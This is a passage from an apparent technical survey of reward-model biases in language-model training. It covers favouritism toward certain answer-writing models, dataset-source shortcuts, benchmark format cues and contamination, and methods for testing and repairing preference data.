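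That is weaker evidence for a source shortcut than it seems. The team held out only some second-wave users, so the model could have learned from the others any rule that worked for the whole wave. The held-out users' pairs would then have had high probabilities and little memorization, but they had low probabilities and high memorization. These users' choices may have been hard to predict unless the model had trained on them. A shortcut that works throughout a source raises a pair's probability whether or not the model trained on that pair, so its effect cancels when memorization is calculated as the difference between the two probabilities. If the experiment is repeated to look for source shortcuts, the probabilities on held-out pairs will therefore be more useful than memorization.

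Twenty-five training runs take a lot of compute, but fewer may be enough. The team repeated the PRISM experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model with ten runs, including each pair in eight and leaving it out of two. The results correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the generator was still among the best predictors of memorization. Both models are small, and the team draws no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

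Verhoeven and colleagues also warn that their results are associations. The generator's name may be a proxy for some quality of its answers that the 84 features did not cover. Establishing a cause would require changing the reward model's internal representations and measuring the effect on its scores.

### Comparing scores with Chatbot Arena ratings

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, used an outside standard for how much favour each generator deserves. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If model $O$ has rating $E_O$ and model $R$ has rating $E_R$, the expected share of wins for $O$ is

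$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_R - E_O)/400}}.$$

The team used five reward models to score many language models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Average scores generally rose with the Arena ratings. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model that researchers had trained further on preference data. It ranked ninth of 24 models by Arena rating, yet some reward models scored it above much stronger models. Many of the other high scorers in AlpacaEval were also small models with this kind of extra training.

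To measure the disagreement, Zhu and colleagues calculate $\hat{P}$, the average over all prompts of the reward model's predicted probability that $O$'s answer beats $R$'s. The "mismatch degree" is

$$\mathrm{MD} = \frac{|\hat{P} - P|}{\max(P,\, 1 - P)}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible error, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The Gemma model's rating was 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's was 1273, so Gemma should have won about 42% of the time. For Skywork-Reward, a widely used reward model based on Llama, the mismatch was 0.639, which corresponds to a predicted win rate for Gemma of about 79%, nearly twice what the ratings imply.

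### Correcting the favour with an offset

The team then tried to remove the excess. They added a constant to the reward model's score for every Gemma answer, chosen so that the average predicted win rate matched the ratings. For Skywork, the constant was negative. They used the adjusted scores to relabel pairs of answers from Gemma and GPT-4o-mini to 20,000 prompts from Preference-700K, and trained the reward model on the new labels for one pass. As a control, they trained another copy on the same pairs with labels from the unadjusted scores.

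The table shows accuracy on the chat section of RM-Bench, a test whose pairs differ subtly in quality and vary in style from plain to elaborate.

| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Original | Control | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 68.7% | 68.9% | 73.9% |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 60.8% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| GRM | 0.508 | 63.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
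| BTRM | 0.162 | 60.0% | 58.5% | 60.2% |

The control rules out the extra training as the reason for Skywork's five-point gain. Results outside chat were weaker. Skywork's average across all of RM-Bench rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, and accuracy on the benchmark's hard comparisons fell for three of the five reward models.

After the correction, Skywork's mismatch for this pair of models dropped to 0.03. Its predictions also moved closer to the Arena ratings for two language models that were not used in the correction. This suggests that Skywork had been overrating traits that several models share.

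The corrected labels give some idea of which stylistic habits are involved. Emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in chosen answers as in rejected ones in the uncorrected labels, but only 0.61 times as often in the corrected labels. For bold text, the ratio fell from about 1.25 to 0.87. The correction replaced a preference for emojis with a preference against them, and neither preference has much to do with whether an answer is good. An offset lowers the scores of all of Gemma's answers equally, including the excellent ones, so it still scores answers partly by who wrote them.

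It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting the reward model's favouritism. When the team repeated the procedure with other pairs of models, larger mismatches generally went with larger improvements (correlation 0.75). But correcting Qwen2.5-72B against GPT-4o-mini, where the mismatch was only 0.088, still raised Skywork's chat accuracy by 1.8 points. A useful further control would apply an offset as large as Gemma's to a model that deserved its scores.

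Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the correction helps a policy. They labelled one DPO dataset with the original Skywork model and another with the corrected one, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each. The policy trained on the corrected labels scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher on all four accuracy measures of IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. On the strictest measure, accuracy was 56.8% before DPO, 56.2% with the original labels and 57.7% with the corrected ones. The gains are small, and IFEval doesn't measure whether the policy picked up Gemma's style, so the result is only weak evidence about whether policies exploit the bias.

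### What Arena ratings can't settle

A reward model can have a low mismatch even if the content of the answers doesn't affect its scores. For example, a reward model that identified the generator and returned its Arena rating on a suitable scale would have zero mismatch, because its predicted win rates would match the expected ones exactly. The measure can show that a reward model favours a generator too much or too little, but not how much its scores depend on which generator wrote the answer.

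The formula also doesn't show the direction of the error. Zhu and colleagues tested judges that write out their verdicts, using 1,000 pairs of answers from DeepSeek-V3 and the same Gemma model. DeepSeek-R1 had a mismatch of only 0.104, which they took as a sign that reasoning models are less biased. But it chose Gemma's answer 213 times, while the published figures imply an expected share of about 29%. DeepSeek-R1 therefore slightly favored DeepSeek-V3, a model from its own family.

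The ratings are an imperfect standard for other reasons too. Arena voters judged different prompts and answers from those in AlpacaEval. Zhu and colleagues justify using AlpacaEval by its 98% rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, but the two disagree on the Gemma model, the one they care about most. AlpacaEval's automatic judge gives it a win rate of 72.4%, the highest of the 24 models. The judge may share the reward models' bias, as the team suggests, or Gemma may really do better on these prompts. Human votes on the AlpacaEval answers would help show which.

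Voters' tastes also affect the ratings. Movva and colleagues found that on LMArena, as the site is now called, refusing a request made an answer much less likely to win. A generator that complies with dangerous requests could therefore earn a higher rating, and a reward model that favoured it would look well calibrated. When Zhu and colleagues trained Skywork directly on a public set of Arena votes, its RM-Bench accuracy fell from 68.7% to 56.9% on chat and from 95.9% to 71.7% on safety. The mismatch for Gemma stayed high, at 0.459, perhaps because the dataset had too few votes on the models Skywork overrated. Arena votes made a poor training set for this reward model, which is a reason for caution about using them to decide what rating a generator deserves.

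One overall rating also doesn't show differences between tasks. Skywork's mismatch for the Gemma model ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. If Gemma's real strength varies with the task, comparing every category with the same overall rating will count some of that variation as bias.

Changes in the ratings over time seem less of a problem. In later ratings, GPT-4o-mini scores 1316 and Gemma 1278, which raises Gemma's expected win rate from about 42% to 45%. Repeating the correction with these ratings left Skywork's average RM-Bench accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.4%.

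### Measuring whether a familiar style scores higher

A reward model might respond to a model's style even when another model wrote the answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this without using the writer's name. A language model gives every text a probability, and text that resembles its own writing usually gets a high one. For language model $m$ and answer $y$ to prompt $x$, they calculate

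$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{number of bytes in } y}.$$

Dividing by bytes makes models that split text into different tokens comparable. A plain, predictable answer gets a high probability from almost any model, so the team subtracts the median for the other models in a panel:

$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m} s_p(y \mid x).$$

If an answer gets −0.40 from Qwen and a median of −0.50 from the others, $\Delta s$ for Qwen is +0.10, so the answer is more typical of Qwen than of the other models. Style sensitivity is the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward model's scores. A positive value means that answers more typical of model $m$ tend to score higher.

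The panel had ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Five reward models scored 4,800 answers from a dataset with 24 generators, two for each of 2,400 prompts. The table gives the correlations for four of the ten styles and the mean absolute correlation over all ten.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-chat | Gemma-2-9B-it | Average size, all ten |
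|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 | 0.10 |

The average correlations are small, but every reward model has at least one correlation between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value. The largest is 0.37, so that style accounts for roughly 14% (0.37 squared) of the variation in that reward model's rankings. An average correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1%.

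All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although none was built from that model. The two Skywork models built from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B had correlations of only 0.06 and −0.05 with those models' styles. A preference for the reward model's own base model therefore doesn't explain the strongest result. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up the styles of generators that are common in preference data, but they didn't vary the training data to test this.

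They checked that the correlations hold under other choices, such as another way of averaging the panel, a different kind of correlation and smaller panels. None of these checks controls for answer quality. Strong recent models may write text to which Qwen2.5 assigns high probability, while older models may not. Good answers would then be typical of Qwen2.5 and would deserve their higher scores.

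Pooling answers to different prompts also creates a statistical problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models can give generally higher scores to one prompt's answers than to another's, and some prompts may also draw answers that are more typical of Qwen. Together, these effects could make reward correlate with how typical an answer is of Qwen without affecting the choice between two answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues similarly criticize a method for correcting length bias, pointing out that a correlation across prompts may be weak evidence of how a reward model selects among answers to one prompt.

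Their data would allow a better test. For each prompt, a developer could take the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, do the same for $\Delta s$, and then correlate the two differences across prompts. Anything shared by both answers would cancel.

The labels could also help show whether the reward model favours answers typical of Qwen2.5 because they are better or because of their style. The developer could compare the model's accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer is more typical of Qwen2.5 with its accuracy on pairs where the rejected answer is. If the two groups are equally hard, a reward model that judges only quality should be about equally accurate on both. Accuracy of 85% on the first group and 65% on the second would suggest that the model relies on the style, even if answers in that style are better on average.

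Fein and colleagues class style sensitivity among the biases that they couldn't fix by removing a single direction from the hidden states.

### Favour for a reward model's relatives

A reward model might also favour answers from its own base model or related models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark that can be used to test this. It has 1,865 prompts, with answers from 20 language models and some written by people. In most sections, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones. As Fein and colleagues describe the result, reward models ranked answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average.

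This finding uses the inverse rank, which counts the top-ranked answer as 1, the next as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. It captures who wrote the answer, while style sensitivity captures whose writing the answer resembles, so the two measures can disagree without either being wrong.

An average rank can't show whether the favour is deserved, and it may be, because reward models inherit abilities from their base models. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on the same combination of preference data. The one based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on the benchmark's mathematics section, against 61.7% for the one based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If the Qwen-based reward model ranks Qwen's mathematical answers highly, it may be identifying correct solutions that the Llama-based one misses.

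A fairer test would compare two such reward models on the same answers. Suppose each prompt has one answer from Qwen and one from Llama, both incorrect. If the Qwen-based reward model ranks Qwen's answer higher 60% of the time and the Llama-based one does so 48% of the time, the general quality of Qwen's answers can't explain the 12-point difference, because both reward models judged the same answers. Using only incorrect answers doesn't remove every difference in skill, since one mistake may be worse than another, but it rules out the ability to spot correct answers as the cause.

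To test whether training on a particular generator's answers makes a reward model favour that generator, a developer can train two reward models from the same base model, one with pairs that contain the generator's answers and one without, and compare how they rank its new answers. The two training sets should be the same size and cover the same tasks. If the model trained on the generator's answers ranks the new ones higher than the other model does, the developer can check whether the higher rankings agree with correctness or new human votes.

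Relatedness also matters when a reward model trains a policy. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy had different starting models. Fein and colleagues suggest that style sensitivity may be part of the reason. A fixed bonus for answers from related models can't explain the drop, because all the answers in a PPO run come from one policy and would get the same bonus.

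### Putting a pair in another source's clothes

The tests so far are mostly about generators. A developer can test whether a reward model applies different rules to different data sources by rewriting the prompt in another source's style while keeping the request and both answers the same. If the model's preference for some surface feature then reverses, the prompt's style caused the change.

Consider the question about getting red wine out of a cotton shirt. One version could be a short question of the kind that crowdworkers typed for HH-RLHF, and another a chatty post that would look at home on Reddit. Both must contain the same facts and ask for the same thing. The two answers give identical advice, but one also has a flippant joke, a feature that helped on Reddit and hurt in HH-RLHF. Let $x_d$ be the request in the style of source $d$, and let

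$$G_d = r(x_d, y_{\text{joke}}) - r(x_d, y_{\text{plain}}).$$

In the notation used earlier for the parts of a score, the change in this gap between sources $a$ and $b$ is

$$G_a - G_b = (g_a - g_b)\,\Delta s,$$

provided that the rewriting leaves the quality difference between the answers unchanged. The source's bonus cancels as before, and so does the general weight $w$, which leaves only the source-specific part of the rule.

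A developer could run the test as follows.

1. Use the source-by-source comparison of partial-input predictors to find a surface feature that helps in one source and hurts in another. Both sources should involve the same kind of task.
2. Write several hundred new requests in both styles. Use a source classifier to confirm that each version resembles the intended source, and have people check that the requests are equivalent.
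3. Have a model that contributed to neither source write a plain answer to each request. Then add the surface feature without changing the content. New answers matter because old ones may give away their source.
4. Score both answers under both prompts, and also under a paraphrase that keeps the original source's style. The paraphrase shows how much the gap moves when the wording changes for any reason.
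5. Ask raters to compare the same answers under the same prompts.

Suppose the reward model reverses its preference in 22% of cases when the prompt is rewritten in the other source's style, and in 8% when the prompt is paraphrased. The source's style accounts for the difference of about 14 percentage points. The reversals should also go in the direction that the two sources' training labels predict. If they go equally often in both directions, the reward model is probably just sensitive to wording.

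Counting reversals alone would miss much of the source's effect. If the plain answer leads by three points under one prompt and two under the other, the preference hasn't reversed, but the source has changed the gap by one point. The developer should also report the average change in the gap.

The raters' judgments show whether the reward model should score a feature differently when the prompt's style changes. People may enjoy a joke more in reply to a chatty post, and a reward model that matches this preference is correct. Padding would make a clearer test than jokes, since people have no obvious reason to want it in answers to informal questions. If the reward model raises scores for padding under one source's style and lowers them under the other's, while raters dislike padding under both, the developer has good evidence of a source shortcut.

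Restyling goes further than the prompt replacements by Mao and colleagues, which changed the request and kept the source, because it changes a prompt's apparent source while keeping the request. It can't be used on every pair of sources. A prompt from a harmlessness dataset often reveals its source by asking for something dangerous, and rewriting can't remove that clue without changing the request.

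Finally, the developer should repeat the test on a reward model trained without one of the two sources. If its gap changes just as much, the reliance probably came from the remaining data or from the language model used to initialize the reward model, and removing the suspected source wouldn't fix it.

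## Testing on datasets and answer-writing models left out of training

In a held-out-source test, the developer leaves a whole source out of training and measures how often the reward model picks the chosen answer on comparisons from that source. This can reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to look for, whereas rewriting prompts in another source's style tests one suspected rule at a time. However, other differences between sources can also lower the score.

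### Why an ordinary test split misses the problem

Developers usually set aside a few per cent of their pairs, chosen at random, for testing. Those pairs come from the same sources, generators and raters as the training pairs, in the same proportions. A reward model that has only memorised its training pairs will do badly on the test pairs, but a source shortcut will work as well on them as it did in training.

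The rule that picks the longer answer in Anthropic Helpful and the shorter one in RAIL would keep its 62.5% accuracy on new pairs from the same mix. On UltraFeedback, a reward model using this rule would score 56% if it treated the prompts like Anthropic Helpful's and 44% if it treated them like RAIL's. A single held-out source can therefore make a shortcut look harmless, so it is better to hold out several in turn.

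### What to leave out

To hold out a source, the developer trains a reward model on the rest of the mixture and tests it on that source. Comparing it with a second reward model, trained on the same number of pairs from the full mixture, shows how much the missing source matters.

Sources left out of training must not overlap with those kept in. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang and colleagues) notes that Skywork's preference data combines several existing datasets, including HelpSteer2. Leaving out HelpSteer2 but keeping Skywork's data could therefore leave many of the same pairs in training. Prompts can overlap too. Wang's team took their general prompts from WildChat partly because HelpSteer2 had already used ShareGPT.

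Holding out a generator means removing every pair in which it wrote either answer. If HelpSteer3-Preference's 17 generators, two to a pair, all appeared equally often, holding out one would remove about 12% of the pairs. But six of the 17 are Mistral models, and holding out only one of them would leave closely related models in training. Under the same assumption, holding out all six would remove about 60% of the pairs, and holding out the four Gemma models would remove about 43%.

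Rater groups are the hardest to isolate. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the vendor Translated supplied all the annotators for the multilingual part and none for the rest, so holding out Translated's annotators also holds out every multilingual prompt. HH-RLHF has a similar problem because its crowdworkers wrote the prompts they judged. The clean solution is to have new raters label pairs that the reward model's original raters also judged.

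### Moving between six datasets

Le and colleagues used the three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets from the length table. They trained each reward model on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and the two others of the same kind. They mainly studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, but for reference they also trained models on the original, or "gold", labels. The table gives the gold-label results for Llama-3.1-8B on the helpfulness data, averaged over three runs.

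| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model loses 18.4 points when it moves to Anthropic Helpful. Some of that loss arises because Anthropic Helpful's labels are harder to predict, since even the model trained on them gets only 72.6% right. Le and colleagues therefore compare the two models on the same test set. For a model $m_S$ trained on source $S$ and a model $m_T$ trained on the target $T$, the gold-transfer gap is

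$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{Acc}(m_T, T) - \mathrm{Acc}(m_S, T).$$

Here the gap between 72.6 and 61.0 is 11.7 points, calculated from the unrounded figures. The other 6.7 points of the drop are the difference between the two models' accuracies on their own sources.

In the opposite direction, the Anthropic Helpful model's accuracy drops only 4.9 points when it is tested on HelpSteer3, yet its gap to a model trained on HelpSteer3 is 11.6 points, almost the same as before. With Qwen3-8B, the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored higher on UltraFeedback (75.2%) than on Anthropic Helpful itself (71.3%), but a model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.4% there. The drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how badly a reward model transfers.

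Across both model families and all 24 combinations of training and target dataset, the gap averages 5.2 points. The average is 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness ones. Four of the gaps are negative, all with PKU-SafeRLHF as the target. A Llama model trained on RAIL got 96.5% of PKU-SafeRLHF's test pairs right, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF got 89.3%, despite having over three times as many training pairs available. So the accuracy of a model trained on the target dataset isn't an upper limit for models trained on other datasets.

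Accuracy on the training source can also be a bad guide to accuracy elsewhere. A Llama model trained with SEAM, a method for learning from a weaker model's labels, scored only 58.4% on HelpSteer3, its training source. On Anthropic Helpful it scored 62.9%, slightly more than the model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels.

Reward models trained on other datasets also did worse at choosing among four UltraFeedback answers. With ordinary training on a weaker model's labels, the model trained on UltraFeedback picked the top-rated answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the model trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful.

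### What the gap can't tell apart

The 11.7-point gap shows that training on Anthropic Helpful helps a reward model predict that dataset's labels in a way that training on HelpSteer3 doesn't. The benefit could come from learning about unfamiliar tasks, or from learning the crowdworkers' standards or a shortcut.

The lower-scoring model may not be the one that learned the shortcut. The Anthropic Helpful model scored 72.6% on an ordinary test split of its own dataset, so its score includes any gain from shortcuts that work within that dataset. A HelpSteer3 model that used no shortcuts could still score lower.

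The labels are another reason for caution. Bai's team agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time. That figure comes from different pairs, but it suggests that a reward model could score 61% on Anthropic Helpful while judging about as well as the researchers who collected the data.

Anthropic Helpful also has about 6.5 times as many training pairs as HelpSteer3, which could account for part of the 11.7 points. The extra data can't explain the gap in the other direction, where the model trained on the larger dataset did worse.

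A small gap doesn't rule out shortcuts, because sources can share them. In all three harmlessness datasets, the preferred answers tend to be shorter, so a reward model that scored brief refusals highly would transfer well between them. Length can't be the whole explanation, since picking the shorter answer would be right only about 62% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF. Still, the small average gap on these datasets is weak evidence that the reward models judge harm well.

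### A design that would separate the causes

Le and colleagues leave separating the effects of prompts, answers and labelling rules to future work. In an experiment on HH-RLHF, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the prompt type and the standard of judgement independently, and a developer could vary the answers independently too.

The developer would build eight test sets, one for every combination of prompts, generators and raters from two sources. Each source's generators answer both sets of prompts, and each source's raters, with their usual instructions, judge all the resulting pairs. The developer then tests a reward model from each source on all eight sets and calculates

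$$D = \mathrm{Acc}(m_A) - \mathrm{Acc}(m_B).$$

A hard test set lowers both models' accuracy, so difficulty affects $D$ much less than it affects either score alone.

With HelpSteer3 as $A$ and Anthropic Helpful as $B$, the published results give two of the eight values. $D$ is +11.6 when everything comes from HelpSteer3 and −11.7 when everything comes from Anthropic Helpful, a swing of about 23 points. If changing only the prompts lowered $D$ from +11.6 to +9, and changing only the answers lowered it to −4, the answers would account for much more of the swing than the prompts. The remaining combinations matter because the effect of new answers may depend on the prompts or the raters.

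If the swing came mainly from changing the raters, the raters in the two sources would have different standards, and the developer would have to choose between them. If it came from changing the answers while the raters stayed the same, at least one reward model would be failing to generalise. That model could be relying on a shortcut, or it could just be unfamiliar with the new answers. To tell which, the developer can take a surface rule that predicts the label in the training source and divide the new pairs by whether the rule picks the right answer. Unfamiliarity should lower accuracy in both groups, whereas reliance on the rule should lower it mainly where the rule is wrong.

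With 2,000 pairs for each combination of prompts and generators, the design needs 8,000 pairs and 16,000 judgements, not counting repeat ratings. It also needs sources whose generators are still available, which may exclude some older datasets.

### Source cues inside RewardBench

Many developers use a public benchmark as their held-out test, but the benchmark's own prompts, generators and raters can also reveal the label. For example, a typeset box marks the chosen solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward models depend on this box by swapping the formats of the chosen and rejected solutions without changing the mathematics. The table shows six of the ten models it tested.

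| Reward model | Accuracy with original formats | Accuracy with formats swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 95% | 73% |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 27B | 91% | 71% |
| GRM, Llama 3B | 93% | 80% |
| URM, Llama 8B | 98% | 91% |
| GRM, Llama 8B | 91% | 86% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 94% | 95% |

After the swap, scores for chosen solutions fell substantially and scores for rejected ones rose, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the formats. The accuracy of a reward model that used only the format would have dropped from 100% to 0%, so all of these models also use the content. The original formats raise a biased model's accuracy and the swapped ones lower it, so its accuracy without the cue is probably in between. Giving both solutions the same format would measure that accuracy directly.

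The cue also distorts comparisons between models. The Llama-based Skywork model starts about level with InternLM2 and ends 22 points behind. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, including typos and paraphrases. The most accurate scalar reward model on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of them.

The correct and incorrect solutions also come from different writers. According to *AceMath* (2024), a report on language models for mathematics, people wrote the correct ones and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, so knowing the writer is enough to label every pair. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference in style to people's habit of skipping steps. Their alternative benchmark, RewardMATH, compares each correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, with nine incorrect ones from various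 models.

According to *AceMath*, most reward models score about 30% or lower on RewardMATH, while the best score over 95% on RewardBench's mathematics problems. This gap overstates the drop in performance, because RewardMATH requires a model to rank one solution above nine others. If the nine comparisons were independent, a model that got each one right 87.5% of the time would get all nine right only 30% of the time. The change in rankings is more informative. Kim and colleagues found that a small OpenAssistant model near the top of RewardBench scored lower on RewardMATH than the model at the bottom of RewardBench. RewardMATH scores also correlated strongly with the results of policies optimised against the reward models, while RewardBench scores hardly did.

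RewardBench also contains a cue from the rater, because GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some prompts in the "Chat Hard" section. Wang and colleagues point out that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. On those prompts, such models are tested on new pairs but with labels from the same judge as in training.

### New prompts and harder choices in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to avoid reusing prompts that developers might already have trained on. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, collected through the WildChat project. The team found no overlap between the benchmark's prompts and twenty common language model evaluations. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers.

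Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The unseen prompts can't explain the whole drop, because most sections ask the model to pick one answer out of four, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. If the comparisons were independent, a model that preferred the right answer to each wrong one 95% of the time would pick it out of four 86% of the time, and a score of 75% would correspond to 91% accuracy on single comparisons. The tasks are also new and often harder. Even the top model in the original results, a Llama-based model from Skywork's second series, scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

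Comparing two groups of reward models gives better evidence of overfitting to RewardBench, the older benchmark. Malik and colleagues trained many models without tuning them to either benchmark, and those models' scores on the two benchmarks agreed closely. Scores agreed less closely for other developers' models, and the team suggests that some of those developers had, in effect, optimised for RewardBench.

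Answers to unseen prompts can still contain cues about how they were produced. The benchmark's factual section includes some answers sampled normally and others from models told to slip in subtle errors. Two language models then judged which answers were accurate. If the instruction to add errors left traces in the writing, a reward model could use them without checking any facts. A predictor that sees only the answers, trained on those for some prompts and tested on those for others, would show whether such traces exist.

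*RMGAP* prevents this kind of cue from working, because each answer in a set of four suits a different prompt. A reward model that simply favoured one generator would get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right. The benchmark has 1,097 of these sets, written by seven language models. The answers vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and each prompt comes in three wordings.

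*RMGAP* tests whether a reward model can match a style to a request, such as a legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models got 70.0% of pairwise comparisons right and picked the best of four answers 49.3% of the time. The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 with an average of 84.1% picked the best of four only 46.6% of the time. A low score on *RMGAP* isn't by itself a sign of a source shortcut, because a reward model could be poor at matching style and still recognise correct answers.

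### When outsiders can't check what was held out

A test source is held out only if the training data excludes it, which outsiders often can't check. Zhilin Wang, first author on the *HelpSteer3-Preference* paper, raises this problem in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). Skywork's second series of reward models had beaten all others on seven benchmarks, but Skywork had not released the training data, which for one model included 40 million pairs. The first version of an earlier Skywork dataset had accidentally overlapped with RewardBench. Skywork then removed pairs that shared long word sequences with the benchmark, but paraphrased questions can pass this filter.

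Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench, another benchmark with public data. Its knowledge questions include an instruction to repeat the letter of the final answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed the instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the answers, which still stated the chosen letter elsewhere. A reward model that judged the reasoning should have scored about the same after this change.

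| Skywork reward model | Original | Without the repeated letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, second series, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama 8B, second series | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, second series | 69.5% | 63.6% |
| Llama 8B, first series, v0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 8B, first series, v0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% |

The model trained on the most data lost 13.6 points and fell behind the model most closely related to it, while the others lost 4.6 to 5.9. Wang concludes that the first model is overfitted to JudgeBench's template and that its training data may have included benchmark material. The test has only 154 pairs, so 13.6 points is a net loss of 21 pairs, compared with seven to nine for the others. This difference suggests Wang is right but is far from proving it. The smaller losses may simply mean that a clearly repeated answer is easier to judge.

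Wang proposes that benchmarks label each reward model by whether its data and weights are public, and that some benchmarks keep their test data private. A private test set would stop developers from training on its pairs, but it could still contain cues like RewardBench's boxed answers. Outsiders would find those cues harder to spot.

### Reading a reported accuracy

A reader can ask the following about any published accuracy for a reward model.

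1. **What do the training and test pairs share?** A different dataset name isn't enough if the prompts, generators or raters are the same.
2. **What would guessing score?** A result of 50% is worthless with two answers to choose from, but twice the rate of guessing with four.
3. **What would a simple rule score on the same pairs?** The obvious candidates are length, formatting, the generator's name and an answers-only predictor. If one of them gets 70%, a reward model's 75% is much less impressive.
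4. **How hard is the test source?** A model trained on that source gives one reference point, and agreement between independent raters gives another.
5. **Does the average hide opposite results?** Malik and colleagues trained the same language model on two preference collections. The average scores on RewardBench 2 were 63.5% with the Tulu data and 66.7% with the Skywork data. The Tulu version was 11 points better on factual accuracy, and the Skywork version was 22 points better at staying on topic.
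6. **How many pairs are there?** RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts for precise instructions, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of nearly eight points either way.
7. **Does the score survive edits that shouldn't matter?** Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, offer a statistical test of whether a reward model has systematic weaknesses under such changes.
8. **What will the reward model be used for?** Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. For reinforcement learning they were much less informative. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, and results dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found only a weak link between accuracy and policy performance, as did Kim, Kang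 and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, for existing benchmarks.

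## Repairing the comparisons

If the tests show that a reward model relies on where its training pairs came from, a developer can change the pairs and retrain the model. A pair's origin can predict its winner through the generators' styles, a surface rule that differs between sources, or the tastes of a source's raters. Few repairs address all three. The table lists the repairs roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

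| Repair | Must the developer name the shortcut? | Generators' styles | Source-specific rule | Raters' tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the generators | No, but the generators must be known | Removes the advantage of recognising them | Leaves it | Leaves them |
| Add sources | No | Dilutes them | Can create one | Helps only if the same raters judge several kinds of prompt |
| Add answers to other prompts | No | Weakens them | May leave it | Leaves them |
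| Add rewritten losing answers | Yes | Weakens the named features | Works only if the new pairs cover every source | Leaves them |
| Add ties | Usually | Weakens whatever differs within the ties | Works only if the ties cover every source | Depends on who judges the ties |
| Reweight the pairs | No, but a benchmark or trusted dataset must expose it | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on whose labels the benchmark uses |

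These entries follow from how the repairs work. The studies below mostly tested features such as length, formatting and emojis, and none tested whether a repair stopped a reward model from using a comparison's source.

### Balancing the generators

Generators are badly out of balance in one popular dataset. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses 74,508 pairs from Skywork's preference data. In 22,624 of them, from the Magpie Ultra collection, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answer and a base model wrote the rejected one. Some rejected answers contain stray formatting markers or continue into an invented conversation. A reward model can therefore rank 30% of these pairs correctly by recognising a base model's output.

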